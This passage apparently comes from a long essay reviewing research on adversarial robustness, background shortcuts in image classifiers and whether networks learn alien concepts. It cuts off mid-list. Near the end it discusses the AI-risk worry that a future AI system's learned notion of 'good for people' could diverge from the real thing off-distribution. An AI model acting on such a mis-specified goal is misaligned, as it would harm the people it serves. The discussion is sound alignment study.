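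In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues used a cue that one couldn't point to in the picture. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs, making 999 in every 1,000 bluish and the rest greenish, with no connection between colour and animal. A network trained on these lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy when all the test pictures were greenish. They suggest that the network had used the difference between the blue and green channels, which was a normal copy of the photograph in nearly all the training pictures but a negative in the test pictures. They add that the useful signal in such a cue is weak, so a network relies on it heavily only when exceptions are very rare. The same should hold for other faint cues.

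These experiments explain how a network can learn to use a faint pattern, but the researchers chose cues that would mislead it later. The patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' permuted set help with new photographs, so relying on them is not the same mistake as relying on a bush or a hospital. It is also unclear whether natural faint patterns are easier to learn than shapes. The noise in unlearnable pictures is clearly easier to learn than shapes, but on the permuted set, whether networks relied more on the faint patterns or on the shapes depended on the attack.

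## Does removing one kind of cue remove the others?

Networks may well learn non-robust features, such as faint patterns, and shortcuts, such as grassy backgrounds, because both lower the loss. But if the two were one phenomenon, a method that reduces reliance on one should also reduce reliance on the other, at least somewhat. Researchers have developed adversarial training to reduce reliance on non-robust features and other methods to target shortcuts.

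### Why an attacker makes spurious features useful

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training can make a network rely more on backgrounds. They started with a simple model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The number depends directly on the *core* features. The *spurious* features correlate with the core features but add no further information about the number, so the best model gives them zero weight when there is no attacker.

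Now suppose that an attacker can change the features within a budget ε. The attack can shift the prediction by at most ε × N, where N measures the overall size of the weights, and the attacker will always shift it in the direction that makes the error worse. An error of size e therefore becomes e + εN. If the features and the noise follow normal distributions, squaring this and averaging over the data gives

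adversarial loss = σ² + 2cσεN + ε²N²,

where σ is the typical size of the error without an attack and c is √(2/π), or about 0.8. Ordinary training only tries to reduce σ. Adversarial training can also lower the loss by reducing N, even if σ gets slightly larger.

Using spurious features is one way to reduce N. If a spurious feature always has the same value as a core feature, a model that gives the core feature a weight of 1 makes the same predictions as one that gives each feature a weight of 0.5. The table shows N for these two models and for a third that uses only a spurious feature always three times as large as the core feature. N depends on whether the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to the features, the square root of the sum of their squares, or the change to each feature.

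| Model | Limit on the sum | Limit on the total change | Limit on each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both features equally | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Enlarged spurious copy only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If a model uses both features, the attacker has to split the allowed change between them under either of the first two limits. When the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker can change both by the full amount, so using the copy gives no protection unless the copy is larger. A real spurious feature isn't a perfect copy, so relying on it also increases σ, and adversarial training has to balance that increase against any protection the feature gives.

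Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations with two core features and three spurious ones. Under the first two limits, larger attack budgets made the model put more weight on the spurious features. Under the limit on each feature, this happened only when the spurious features were on a larger scale. The researchers then weakened the correlation between the core and spurious features in the test data. This consistently reduced performance more in models that used all five features than in models restricted to the core features.

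The simulation assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. This is reasonable for a bird and its background, but not for a colour tint that covers both.

### Backgrounds in twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues then compared twenty ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet with ordinary networks of the same sizes. Ten were trained against attacks with a limit on the total change to an image, and ten against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel value. Each group of ten included two network sizes, each trained at five settings of the limit.

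On ImageNet-9, they measured how much accuracy a network lost when an object's background was replaced with one from a random class instead of one from the object's own class. On Waterbirds, they trained only a new final layer for each network and measured the gap in accuracy between birds on their usual backgrounds and birds on unusual ones. On RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, they added noise to either the object or its surroundings to see which the network relied on more.

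| Result, compared with ordinary networks | Trained with a limit on the total change | Trained with a limit on each number |
|---|---|---|
| Larger loss from random backgrounds (ImageNet-9) | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Larger gap for unusual backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Less relative sensitivity to the object (RIVAL10) | Yes | Yes |
| Less relative sensitivity to the object (Salient ImageNet-1M) | Yes | No |

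There is strong evidence that training with a limit on the total change makes networks rely more on backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained with the largest limit lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. Training with a limit on each number gave five out of ten, which is what we might see if it had no consistent effect on background reliance. In the paper's appendix, Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training sometimes seems to reduce that reliance, which their theory doesn't explain.

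The theory is also only one possible explanation for the increase. The ResNet-50 with the largest budget classified 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75.8% for the standard network. It may have lost many faint cues from the objects themselves, such as fine details of fur or feathers, leaving the background with a larger share of the remaining evidence. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of background reliance. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that it doesn't always distinguish reliance on the background from confusion between similar classes.

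### Spurious cues that protect against attacks

In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues added a spurious cue to CIFAR-10 by tinting the pictures, making most from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener. They trained ordinary networks on these pictures, then attacked the networks on test pictures with the same tints.

Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate, and the improvement was up to four times as large with an attack as without one. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 of the 255 steps, so a small perturbation couldn't remove it. Similarly, the attack barely affected the background in the earlier artificial dataset.

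The researchers got similar results when they changed the brightness instead of the colour. They also trained and tested networks on ImageNet-9 pictures whose backgrounds matched the class. Compared with random backgrounds, matching backgrounds raised accuracy under attack more than they raised ordinary accuracy in nearly every case.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable to attacks because they rely on spurious correlations in general. A network can become harder to attack by relying on a large, visible cue unrelated to the task. Moayeri and colleagues accept that the spurious features they studied may differ from those that other researchers blame for adversarial examples.

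### Blurred pictures and unfamiliar rooms

These results are compatible with evidence that adversarial training helps on altered data, such as the medical images on which adversarially trained networks performed better under blur and noise. Blurring photographs of cows on grass degrades both the animal and the background but doesn't change how often they appear together, so a network that relies on the background can still do well.

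To check this, Moayeri and colleagues tested adversarially trained and ordinary networks on two datasets. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with added blur, noise and similar damage. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Since adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, the researchers divided each network's accuracy on each dataset by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was about the same for both kinds of network on ImageNet-C, but lower for the adversarially trained ones on ObjectNet.

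The comparison supports their explanation, but ObjectNet varies the viewpoint as well as the background. A chair photographed from above has a different outline, so a network that ignored the room might still fail to recognise it. The pasted backgrounds in ImageNet-9 are better evidence about the effect of backgrounds.

*OoD-Bench* (2021) makes a related distinction between two ways test data can differ from training data. In a *diversity shift*, the test data contain something new, such as sketches after training on cartoons. In a *correlation shift*, the same elements appear but in different combinations, as when landbirds start to appear in front of lakes. *OoD-Bench* leaves open whether any one method can do well under both. A good result on sketches or blurred photographs therefore isn't evidence that a network has stopped using the background.

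Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tried to adapt adversarial training to correlation shifts. They used one perturbation for all the pictures from the same source, rather than a separate one for each picture. They reasoned that a shared perturbation would mostly affect what the pictures have in common, such as the green background in photographs of cats on grass, rather than the cats' pose and fur, which vary. They trained a network on objects with backgrounds from pictures of the same class and tested it on objects with random backgrounds. Accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training. This improvement of 0.7 percentage points is weak evidence for their conclusion that the method effectively removes background information.

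### Measuring both kinds of robustness together

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, help to explain why training with a limit on each number gives such mixed results. They studied a classifier with one core and one spurious feature. They trained a first classifier, used it to perturb the data and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data, rather than analysing full adversarial training.

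Suppose the core feature is typically 2 units from zero, the spurious feature is typically 1 unit from zero, and the attacker moves each by 0.5 towards the wrong answer. In examples that fit the correlation, the typical distances become 1.5 and 0.5. The core feature was twice as large as the spurious one and is now three times as large, so relying on it more can help the second classifier. If the spurious feature is the larger one, the same attack increases its relative size instead.

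Wang and colleagues found that perturbations of this kind can reduce reliance on the spurious feature when the correlation is moderate, or when it is strong but the core feature is easier to learn. When the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to learn, the perturbations increase reliance on it. Full adversarial training gave similar results on their artificial data. In their calculations, a feature that is easier to learn is also further from zero and therefore harder to attack, so it is difficult to say which property matters. They didn't test real images because there is no simple way to measure how easy a real background is to learn.

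*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of robustness, along with object focus, in 326 existing image networks. *Object focus* is how well a network keeps its accuracy when the background comes from another class. *Adversarial robustness* is accuracy under attack, and *style robustness* (which the paper calls out-of-domain robustness) is accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and other unusual renderings, both relative to accuracy on ordinary pictures. The table compares groups of similar networks trained in different ways. Each cell gives the score for ordinary training first.

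| Alternative to ordinary training | Adversarial robustness | Object focus | Style robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Much longer training with an updated recipe | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.52 → 0.31 |
| Self-supervised training, then fine-tuning | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.93 → 0.95 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| Training on pictures with captions | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

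Adversarial training more than quadrupled the first score but reduced object focus only slightly. That drop wasn't statistically significant, so this comparison doesn't confirm that adversarial training increases background reliance. But it is consistent with Moayeri and colleagues' more important finding that adversarial training doesn't generally remove that reliance.

Training on captions made networks far better at recognising unusual renderings. It also seemed to make them less resistant to attacks, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. The longer training made networks more resistant to attacks but worse at recognising unusual renderings.

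Adversarial training did change how much networks relied on one visible cue, texture. On cue-conflict pictures, the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture rose from 0.29 to 0.72. Texture consists largely of fine detail, which small perturbations can disturb more easily than a whole meadow, so it makes sense that adversarial training would affect it more. The cue-conflict test has the problems that Burgert and Kim and their colleagues identified, but those problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large change.

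Across all 326 networks, those with better object focus also tended to score better on most other measures, including adversarial robustness. This is consistent with the comparison between training methods. Some networks are better overall, often because they trained on more data, and that can raise several scores together even if a remedy aimed at one of them doesn't improve the others.

### Training for the worst group

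Background shortcuts have different remedies, such as *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues described in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Group DRO divides the training pictures into groups, such as landbirds on water, and trains the model to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest.

Suppose 95% of the pictures show birds on their usual backgrounds. A network that relies on the background might have a loss of 0.1 on these and 2 on the rest, for an average of about 0.2. A network that doesn't use the background might have a loss of 0.4 on every picture. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it favors the first network. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, which is 2 for the first network and 0.4 for the second, so it favors the second.

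This method can fail when a large network memorises the few unusual pictures. The network's loss on every training group then falls almost to zero, even though it still uses the background on new pictures. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO worked much better with strong regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting the training pictures too closely.

*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 86.0% with almost no change in average accuracy. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports 91.4% worst-group accuracy for group DRO.

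Group DRO doesn't remove the background cue completely. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) altered pictures to change a bird classifier's answer, then measured how much the same alterations affected a separate classifier for land and water backgrounds. The score was 0.35 for an ordinary bird classifier and 0.25 for one trained with group DRO, so the group DRO classifier still shared some features with the background classifier.

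The method also requires someone to know about the shortcut and label every training picture with its group. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that such methods become much harder to use with several spurious cues, because dividing the pictures by every combination of cues leaves very few in the smallest groups.

### Retraining only the last layer

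A simpler remedy, *last-layer retraining*, changes only the weights that the last layer gives to the features from earlier layers. It uses a smaller set of pictures in which the spurious cue no longer predicts the label.

This works because a network that relies on the background has often learned to recognise the bird as well. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) trained networks on the usual biased pictures and tested them on birds with the background removed. Worst-group accuracy was close to 94%, only slightly below that of a network trained on birds without backgrounds. The networks could use the bird's features but gave too much weight to the background when both were present.

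A network's earlier layers may not even need training on Waterbirds images. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a newly trained last layer. The result is partly specific to Waterbirds, since training the earlier layers on the new data did help on the other datasets tested.

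### Do these networks resist attacks?

Last-layer retraining gives us some reason to expect that removing a background shortcut won't protect a network from adversarial attacks. The earlier layers stay the same, so a perturbation changes their output exactly as it did before. If the network's bird features are fragile, giving them more weight won't fix that. The new weights could happen to favour more robust features, but the procedure doesn't select for them.

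Researchers usually judge group DRO and last-layer retraining by worst-group accuracy rather than accuracy under adversarial attack, so there is little direct evidence on whether these methods also affect adversarial robustness. The word "robustness" can hide this gap. For example, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger learning rates make networks rely less on spurious cues, and uses "robustness" to mean only robustness to spurious correlations.

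However, *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports that training networks to rely less on backgrounds improved both performance on ImageNet-9 and resistance to adversarial attacks. The researchers used contrastive learning and related self-supervised methods, but sometimes gave the two copies of a picture different backgrounds, so that matching the backgrounds no longer helped. In one variant, the network also had to learn to tell the original picture apart from one of a different object on the same background.

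This is evidence that fixing one problem can help with the other. But the training also made the networks better in general, and with that variant, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures rose from 67.7% to 69.5%. Hesse and colleagues found that more accurate networks tend to be somewhat harder to attack, so the improved resistance to attack might not come from ignoring backgrounds in particular.

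### What the different effects prove

Adversarial training can greatly reduce a network's vulnerability to small perturbations while leaving its reliance on backgrounds unchanged or making it worse. So these are separate properties, and we can't use one to measure the other. The evidence for the reverse is weaker, because few researchers have removed a network's reliance on backgrounds and then tested the network with adversarial attacks.

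The two problems may still share a cause. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) proposes that networks' strong preference for simple features helps explain both adversarial vulnerability and failures on shifted data. On the paper's artificial datasets, adversarial training made networks somewhat more robust by getting them to combine several simple features, but they still ignored all the complex ones. Adversarial training can therefore improve robustness without removing the preference for simple features.

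Two cues can be of the same kind even if a method removes only one of them. Group DRO might stop a network from using water to recognise waterbirds but not from using a photographer's signature, and both could still be shortcuts. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) found that group DRO protects against changes in the sizes of the groups but not against changes within a group, such as a different mix of pictures of waterbirds on land.

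Some remedies do work more broadly within one kind of cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious patterns that mislead models that answer questions about pictures. Fine-tuning a model on artificial examples of some of these patterns also helped with patterns it hadn't seen, although its overall performance fell. If adversarial training similarly helped with backgrounds, that would be fairly good evidence for a close connection between faint patterns and visible shortcuts. The lack of such an effect is weaker evidence against a connection, because most remedies are narrow.

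The two kinds of cue can also overlap. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) used Waterbirds to repeat Ilyas and colleagues' random relabelling experiment. They also tried *plausible counterfactuals*, changes designed to make a picture resemble real examples of the target class.

| Training pictures | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
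|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Perturbed, with a limit on the total change | 86.1% | 56.6% |
| Perturbed, with a limit on each number | 86.0% | 61.7% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5% | 76.1% |

Networks trained on the perturbed pictures were almost as accurate on average as the network trained on the originals, but did even worse on waterbirds in front of land. The perturbations apparently taught them to rely on the background as well as the bird. Some of this effect could come from the leakage of robust features that Goh measured. But a faint pattern that predicts "waterbird" could come from ripples on the water as easily as from feathers. A pattern from the ripples would be both non-robust and spurious, and adversarial training could remove it while leaving the visible lake as a cue.

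## Which findings support the claim that networks use alien concepts?

A network could use a faint pattern left by ripples on a lake to help it recognise waterbirds, even if nobody looking at the photograph would notice the pattern. Whether that makes the network's concept of a waterbird alien depends on whether "alien" means that people can't see what the network uses or that they can't understand it. The pattern is invisible to people, but ripples are familiar, and someone who found the pattern could explain it in a sentence.

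People who say that networks use alien concepts may be making any of four claims:

- *Different categories*: the network groups things in ways that people wouldn't.
- *Hidden properties*: the network responds to real properties of things that people can't perceive.
- *Local patterns*: the network responds to patterns that exist only in one dataset, or that come from a camera, a file format or the network's own processing.
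- *Untranslatable variables*: the quantities that the network computes have no equivalent in human terms, and people couldn't learn them.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. People can't see the ultraviolet markings on some flowers, but a suitable camera records them and anyone can understand them. A network that used these markings would respond to a hidden property without having any untranslatable variable. Conversely, anyone can see whether a thing is "red or square", though hardly anyone would sort things that way.

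### What each kind of cue can show

The easiest claim to support is that networks use different categories from people. If a network recognises cows partly by the grass, its category is closer to "cow, or something standing in a meadow" than to "cow". That category has no name, but ordinary words can describe it. A background shortcut is therefore evidence only of different categories, because the network is misusing a human concept, grass. The disagreements that Reznik and colleagues measured between people and adversarially trained networks are evidence of the same kind. They show that people and these networks sort pictures differently, but not that either has access to something the other lacks.

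To show that a property is hidden from people, the cue must keep predicting the label in data from independent sources, and people must fail to perceive it in a fair test. The signal for race in chest X-rays meets the first condition well, but the only evidence for the second is radiologists' belief that they can't see it. The evidence on the second condition is stronger for the signal for sex in retinal photographs, because ophthalmologists have tried to tell sex from the photographs and did no better than chance.

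A local pattern stops predicting the label when the dataset, the equipment or the network changes. The noise in unlearnable images is the clearest example, because researchers created it and it doesn't occur in ordinary photographs. The metal token on X-rays is another example, although people can see it.

The claim about untranslatable variables needs the most evidence. People may fail to recognise a pattern at first because they lack time, training or an instrument, so that failure is weak evidence that it can't be explained to them. To support the claim, someone would have to try seriously to describe or teach the pattern and fail.

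Showing that a feature is non-robust isn't enough to establish any of the last three claims. An attack that changes a network's label from "cat" to "deer" could exploit a hidden property of deer, a trace of compression, or a fragile detector for antlers.

### Green and grue

Philosophers have an older version of the question of which categories to trust. Every emerald examined so far is green, so we expect the next one to be green too. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time *t*, or blue after it. If *t* is the start of 2100, every emerald examined so far is also grue. But if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue in 2101. The same observations fit both generalisations, yet nobody takes them as a reason to expect blue emeralds.

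Goodman argued that having a date in its definition doesn't make grue artificial, because which definitions need a date depends on the words we start with. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before *t* and green after it) would have to define "green" as "grue before *t* and bleen after it", so to them green would be the category with a date in it. Goodman concluded that we prefer green only because people have used it in predictions for so long, which might be a historical accident.

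In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that machine-learning researchers now face the same puzzle. For example, shape and position fitted the training pictures equally well for the toy network that sorted stars from moons. An i.i.d. test could not distinguish the two, just as examining another emerald today could not distinguish green from grue.

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that evolution made some similarities easy for us to notice because noticing them helped our ancestors survive, which gives us some reason to trust the categories that strike us as natural. Buckner accepts this but points out that it gives us no reason to distrust other categories, and that our ancestors' survival never depended on understanding protein folding or quantum physics. Quine himself expected maturing sciences to gradually replace our innate sense of similarity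 with whatever categories predicted best.

Neural networks don't share our evolutionary history, so they could start from different categories. If those categories led to better predictions and more control over nature, Buckner thinks Quine would probably have welcomed them. But a theory stated in terms nobody can grasp might never feel like an explanation. Buckner replies that an explanation can have other virtues, such as precision, accuracy, a good fit with other theories, and insensitivity to background conditions. Insensitivity to background conditions is hard to claim for features that a tiny change can reverse, although they may still be stable under changes that occur naturally.

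The weakest step in the argument is from "non-robust" to "inscrutable". Buckner takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans, which the formal definition doesn't imply. Springer and colleagues hypothesise that many non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with larger ones that people can interpret. A network with features like these would be using fragile parts of familiar concepts, not alien ones.

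### Lens flares, migraines and overshoots

Buckner argues that some of the patterns that adversarial examples exploit may be *artefacts*, systematic patterns that arise when an instrument or a method of processing interacts with the world. Researchers first suspected that the patterns were noise that networks had memorised. The relabelling experiments, in which networks learned useful patterns from apparently mislabelled pictures, counted against that explanation, but in Buckner's view they do not establish that the patterns are all real properties of cats and deer.

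A lens flare, for example, carries information about the position and brightness of the light source, so it isn't noise. But its appearance depends on the lens as much as on the light, and someone standing in the scene wouldn't see it.

Buckner gives a more personal example from a stay in Germany. On a cycling route, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably set off a visual migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. Buckner had no such migraines anywhere else in the country, so the aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, though we wouldn't call it a property of the forest.

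The example closest to machine learning is the *Gibbs phenomenon*. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Suppose the signal jumps from −1 to 1. A sum of five waves overshoots the jump, reaching about 1.18 before it settles near 1. With 125 waves the overshoot is much narrower but almost exactly as high, and no finite number of waves removes it. An engineer could use the overshoot to locate the jump very accurately, but would misjudge the signal's height from it.

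Something similar could happen inside a network, which also transforms its input through many steps. Buckner's evidence comes from networks that generate images, where he says it already happens. Early versions left a faint checkerboard pattern in their pictures. Researchers traced the pattern to the step size of one operation and its interaction with the data, then replaced the operation. The colour fringes that networks used to locate patches of a photograph are also an artefact, but they come from the camera lens, not the network.

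### A colour that only birds can see

Some patterns that people can't see are neither familiar properties nor artefacts, so we can't dismiss them all. Buckner's example is colour vision. Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, while most people have three. A patch of plumage that looks dull to us may have a contrast that looks striking to another bird and determines whether a mating display succeeds.

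The bird example supports the possibility of hidden properties, but not the claim about untranslatable variables. An instrument can measure the light that the feathers reflect, and a biologist can then explain the display, even though people can't experience seeing the extra colour.

Buckner's scientific example is more speculative. In its first protein-folding competition, the program AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later work suggested that such programs may rely on "interaction fingerprints", complicated patterns spread along the whole protein chain. Buckner supposes, for the sake of argument, that these fingerprints resemble the non-robust features of image classifiers, because both are complex, widely distributed, useful and hard to understand. These shared properties do not include fragility under attack, which is what makes a feature non-robust.

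### Origin, triangulation and intervention

To tell hidden properties from artefacts, Buckner proposes finding out where a feature comes from, checking whether different methods also find it, and testing the effects of changing it.

Tracing the origin means learning which data, architectures and training settings produce each type of feature. Buckner builds on Goh's distinction between ensembles, which add up many weak patterns, and containments, which mix a robust pattern with a useless one. A containment resembles grue, because it is an arbitrary mixture that one could replace with its robust part at no loss. Ensembles might deserve a place in mature science. (Buckner describes them as robust once combined, whereas the ensembles in Goh's examples remain fragile.)

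*Triangulation* comes from sociology, where no single survey method is fully trustworthy. Researchers ask the same question in several very different ways and place more trust in an answer they get repeatedly. Similarly, researchers can train many kinds of model on the same data and see which features recur.

The test by intervention goes back to a principle in Plato's *Sophist*, that being real means having the power to cause something. Stopping the migraine aura with medicine would change nothing in the forest. But if scientists could alter an interaction fingerprint and reliably get a different protein fold, the fingerprint would be more than an artefact. Buckner's shorter version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* leaves this test out.

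The table applies the tests to patterns from earlier experiments.

| Pattern | Where it comes from | Where it recurs | What happens if someone changes it in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass behind cows | Where cows graze | Wherever they graze | The cow is still a cow |
| Colour fringes | Camera lenses | In more than one training task | The object in the photograph stays the same |
| Hospital clues in X-rays | How hospitals make and pool scans | Within the same hospitals | The patient's lungs stay the same |
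| Faint patterns in CIFAR-10 | Unknown | Across architectures, but less clearly across training methods | Unknown |
| Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks | The training of one network | Hardly at all, even in networks of the same design | They have no known counterpart in the world |
| Race in chest X-rays | Unknown | Across several institutions | Unknown |

Triangulation, which compares different models on the same data, can reveal what a model adds but not what the camera or the dataset adds. Several training methods found the colour fringes, which were artefacts, because every method learned from photographs taken through lenses. Detecting such artefacts requires pictures from different sources, such as the X-rays from different institutions that the researchers used. By that standard, the evidence for a hidden property is stronger for the race signal than for the faint patterns in CIFAR-10,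 because the nearest test of those patterns on new pictures used a dataset drawn from the same collection of web images.

When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers on X-rays, they learned what the network was using. But editing a scan can't show what is connected with the disease, because it doesn't change the disease itself. Adversarial perturbations have the same limitation, since perturbing a picture of a cat doesn't change the cat.

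Even when applied to the right thing, a test that requires causal power excludes many useful signs. A fever is a real sign of infection, even though lowering the patient's temperature doesn't cure the infection. Buckner concedes that the requirement may be too strong, and that some sciences manage with patterns that merely hold across a variety of situations.

### Does an artefact depend on the purpose?

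Buckner raises a serious objection to the category of artefacts. People often define an artefact as something undesirable that processing has introduced, but whether it is undesirable depends on what they want. The Gibbs overshoot might help someone measuring a patient's heart rate, because it makes parts of each heartbeat easier to tell apart, but it could seriously mislead someone who needs the true voltage from the same recording to calibrate a pacemaker. Lens flares can also be deliberate. J. J. Abrams wanted them to suggest a bright future in his first *Star Trek* film, where a fan counted 721.

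The objection succeeds against the word "undesirable", but a pattern's origin is the same whatever anyone wants to use it for. Abrams liked his flares, but they still came from lenses or computer graphics and not from the stars in the story. The claim about alien concepts depends on the pattern's origin, and whether to use the pattern is a separate decision.

Defining an artefact only as the product of an interaction between the world and a processing system would make green an artefact too, because human colour experience also arises from such an interaction. Buckner cites the photograph of a dress whose colours people saw differently because their brains made different assumptions about the lighting. A workable test is to change the instrument and check whether the pattern still follows the object. Any sufficiently sensitive detector will register the light from a bird's feathers, whereas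 a lens flare changes or disappears with a different lens. This test will leave borderline cases, but it separates the examples that matter here.

### A human phenomenon

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial vulnerability is a "human" phenomenon, because non-robust features differ from robust ones only by a human idea of which pictures are similar.

Ilyas and colleagues make this precise for two classes whose measurements follow normal distributions. In the earlier artificial dataset, for example, the averages of the two classes are 2 units apart in shape and only 0.1 apart in the faint stable pattern, so an attacker can reverse the faint pattern much more easily. But the noise in the faint pattern is also twenty times smaller, so the classes are equally far apart on both measurements when distance is counted in standard deviations. An accurate classifier uses distance in standard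 deviations, while the attacker's limit is in the original units. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, in this setting, vulnerability arises from this mismatch.

They also prove that robust training blends the two. The classifier behaves as if each measurement were noisier than it is. For attacks below a certain size, a measurement with variance *v* gets the new variance

*v*/2 + *a* + √(*av* + *v*²/4),

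where *a* increases with the attacker's budget. If *a* is 0.01, the variance of the shape goes from 1 to 1.02, and that of the faint pattern from 0.0025 to about 0.016. An ordinary classifier gives the faint pattern 20 times the weight of the shape, to make up for its small size. The robust classifier gives it only about 3 times the weight.

In this calculation, the faint pattern is another number that correlates with the label, on a scale that people regard as negligible. The calculation doesn't show that the pattern is a different kind of feature from the ones people use. The argument therefore supports the claim that networks use different categories from people, but it leaves open whether the number measures something about deer or about a file format.

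Ilyas and colleagues go further, arguing that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, we can't expect an explanation of its answers to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Some methods for explaining a network's answer favour smooth, recognisable patterns. Such a method might highlight a cat's ears when the network had also used a faint pattern across the whole picture. The explanation would look sensible but omit the faint pattern. They conclude that researchers will have to build human assumptions into the training itself.

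This is a good reason to distrust explanations that look too natural, but a faithful explanation can still be meaningful. People could hardly see the colour fringes, for example, yet the explanation in terms of camera lenses is both faithful and easy to understand. Finding it took some investigation and an experiment.

A neuron that makes no sense by itself is also weak evidence that a network uses alien concepts. Researchers have found single neurons that respond to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs, which no ordinary concept groups together. But if the superposition account is right, one neuron can take part in several ordinary features at once, and the right unit to translate would be a combination of neurons.

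### Squiggles

Some writers on AI risk cite adversarial inputs as the main evidence that AI systems have alien concepts. They point out that even systems that otherwise seem to have learned a concept well respond to features that people find incoherent or can't see. People also can't predict how a system will go wrong on such inputs. These writers worry that a future system might have a category that matches "good for people" on all its training data but differs from it in other cases.

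*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange on this point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learned, like those that adversarial examples expose, and thought that more computing power wouldn't remove them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly probably just takes a larger network and more data, and that adversarial training would then probably work.

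In *Adversarial Spheres*, Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After a million training points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. But the boundary it had learned was a slightly squashed sphere, wrong along most of its axes, so some points on each sphere fell on the wrong side. The network had learned distance from the centre almost correctly, rather than a foreign concept, and an attacker could find the points it misclassified.

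Two results on real pictures favour Christiano, though neither settles the dispute. When Madry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network that read handwritten digits, the successful attacks made changes people could recognise, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to leave a 7 or a 4. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo attacked adversarially trained networks by altering photographs by a total of up to 30, on a scale where two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds often changed their answers as well. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

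Robust networks therefore respond to some of the same small changes to a picture that alter what people see. This is compatible with the finding by Reznik and colleagues that robust networks still disagree with people about many artificial pictures, because the two studies chose their pictures differently. Gaziv and colleagues started from a picture and used the network to find a nearby one, while Reznik and colleagues searched for pictures on which two networks would disagree.

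How much the remaining differences matter depends on the use. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that image models classify in somewhat non-human ways, but argues that they can still be reliable enough for the real world, even outside the training distribution. It suggests that the same might be true of AI systems with alien motivations. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues, on the other side, that a function that is right about nearly all natural inputs isn't safe as the target of an enormous search for unusual ones, because the search will tend to find inputs the function gets wrong. An adversarial attack is a small search of this kind. This argument doesn't depend on networks using alien concepts, since the squashed sphere would fail in the same way.

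### Do different learners converge on the same concepts?

The main opposing view is the *natural abstraction hypothesis* of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. Consider a gear. It contains an enormous number of atoms, all jostling about, but the rest of the machine is affected by little more than the angle through which the gear has turned. Noise wipes out the other details before they reach anything far away. Wentworth makes three claims:

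- Most physical systems have short summaries like this, which contain everything about the system that matters at a distance.
- The summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought, such as "tree" and "car".
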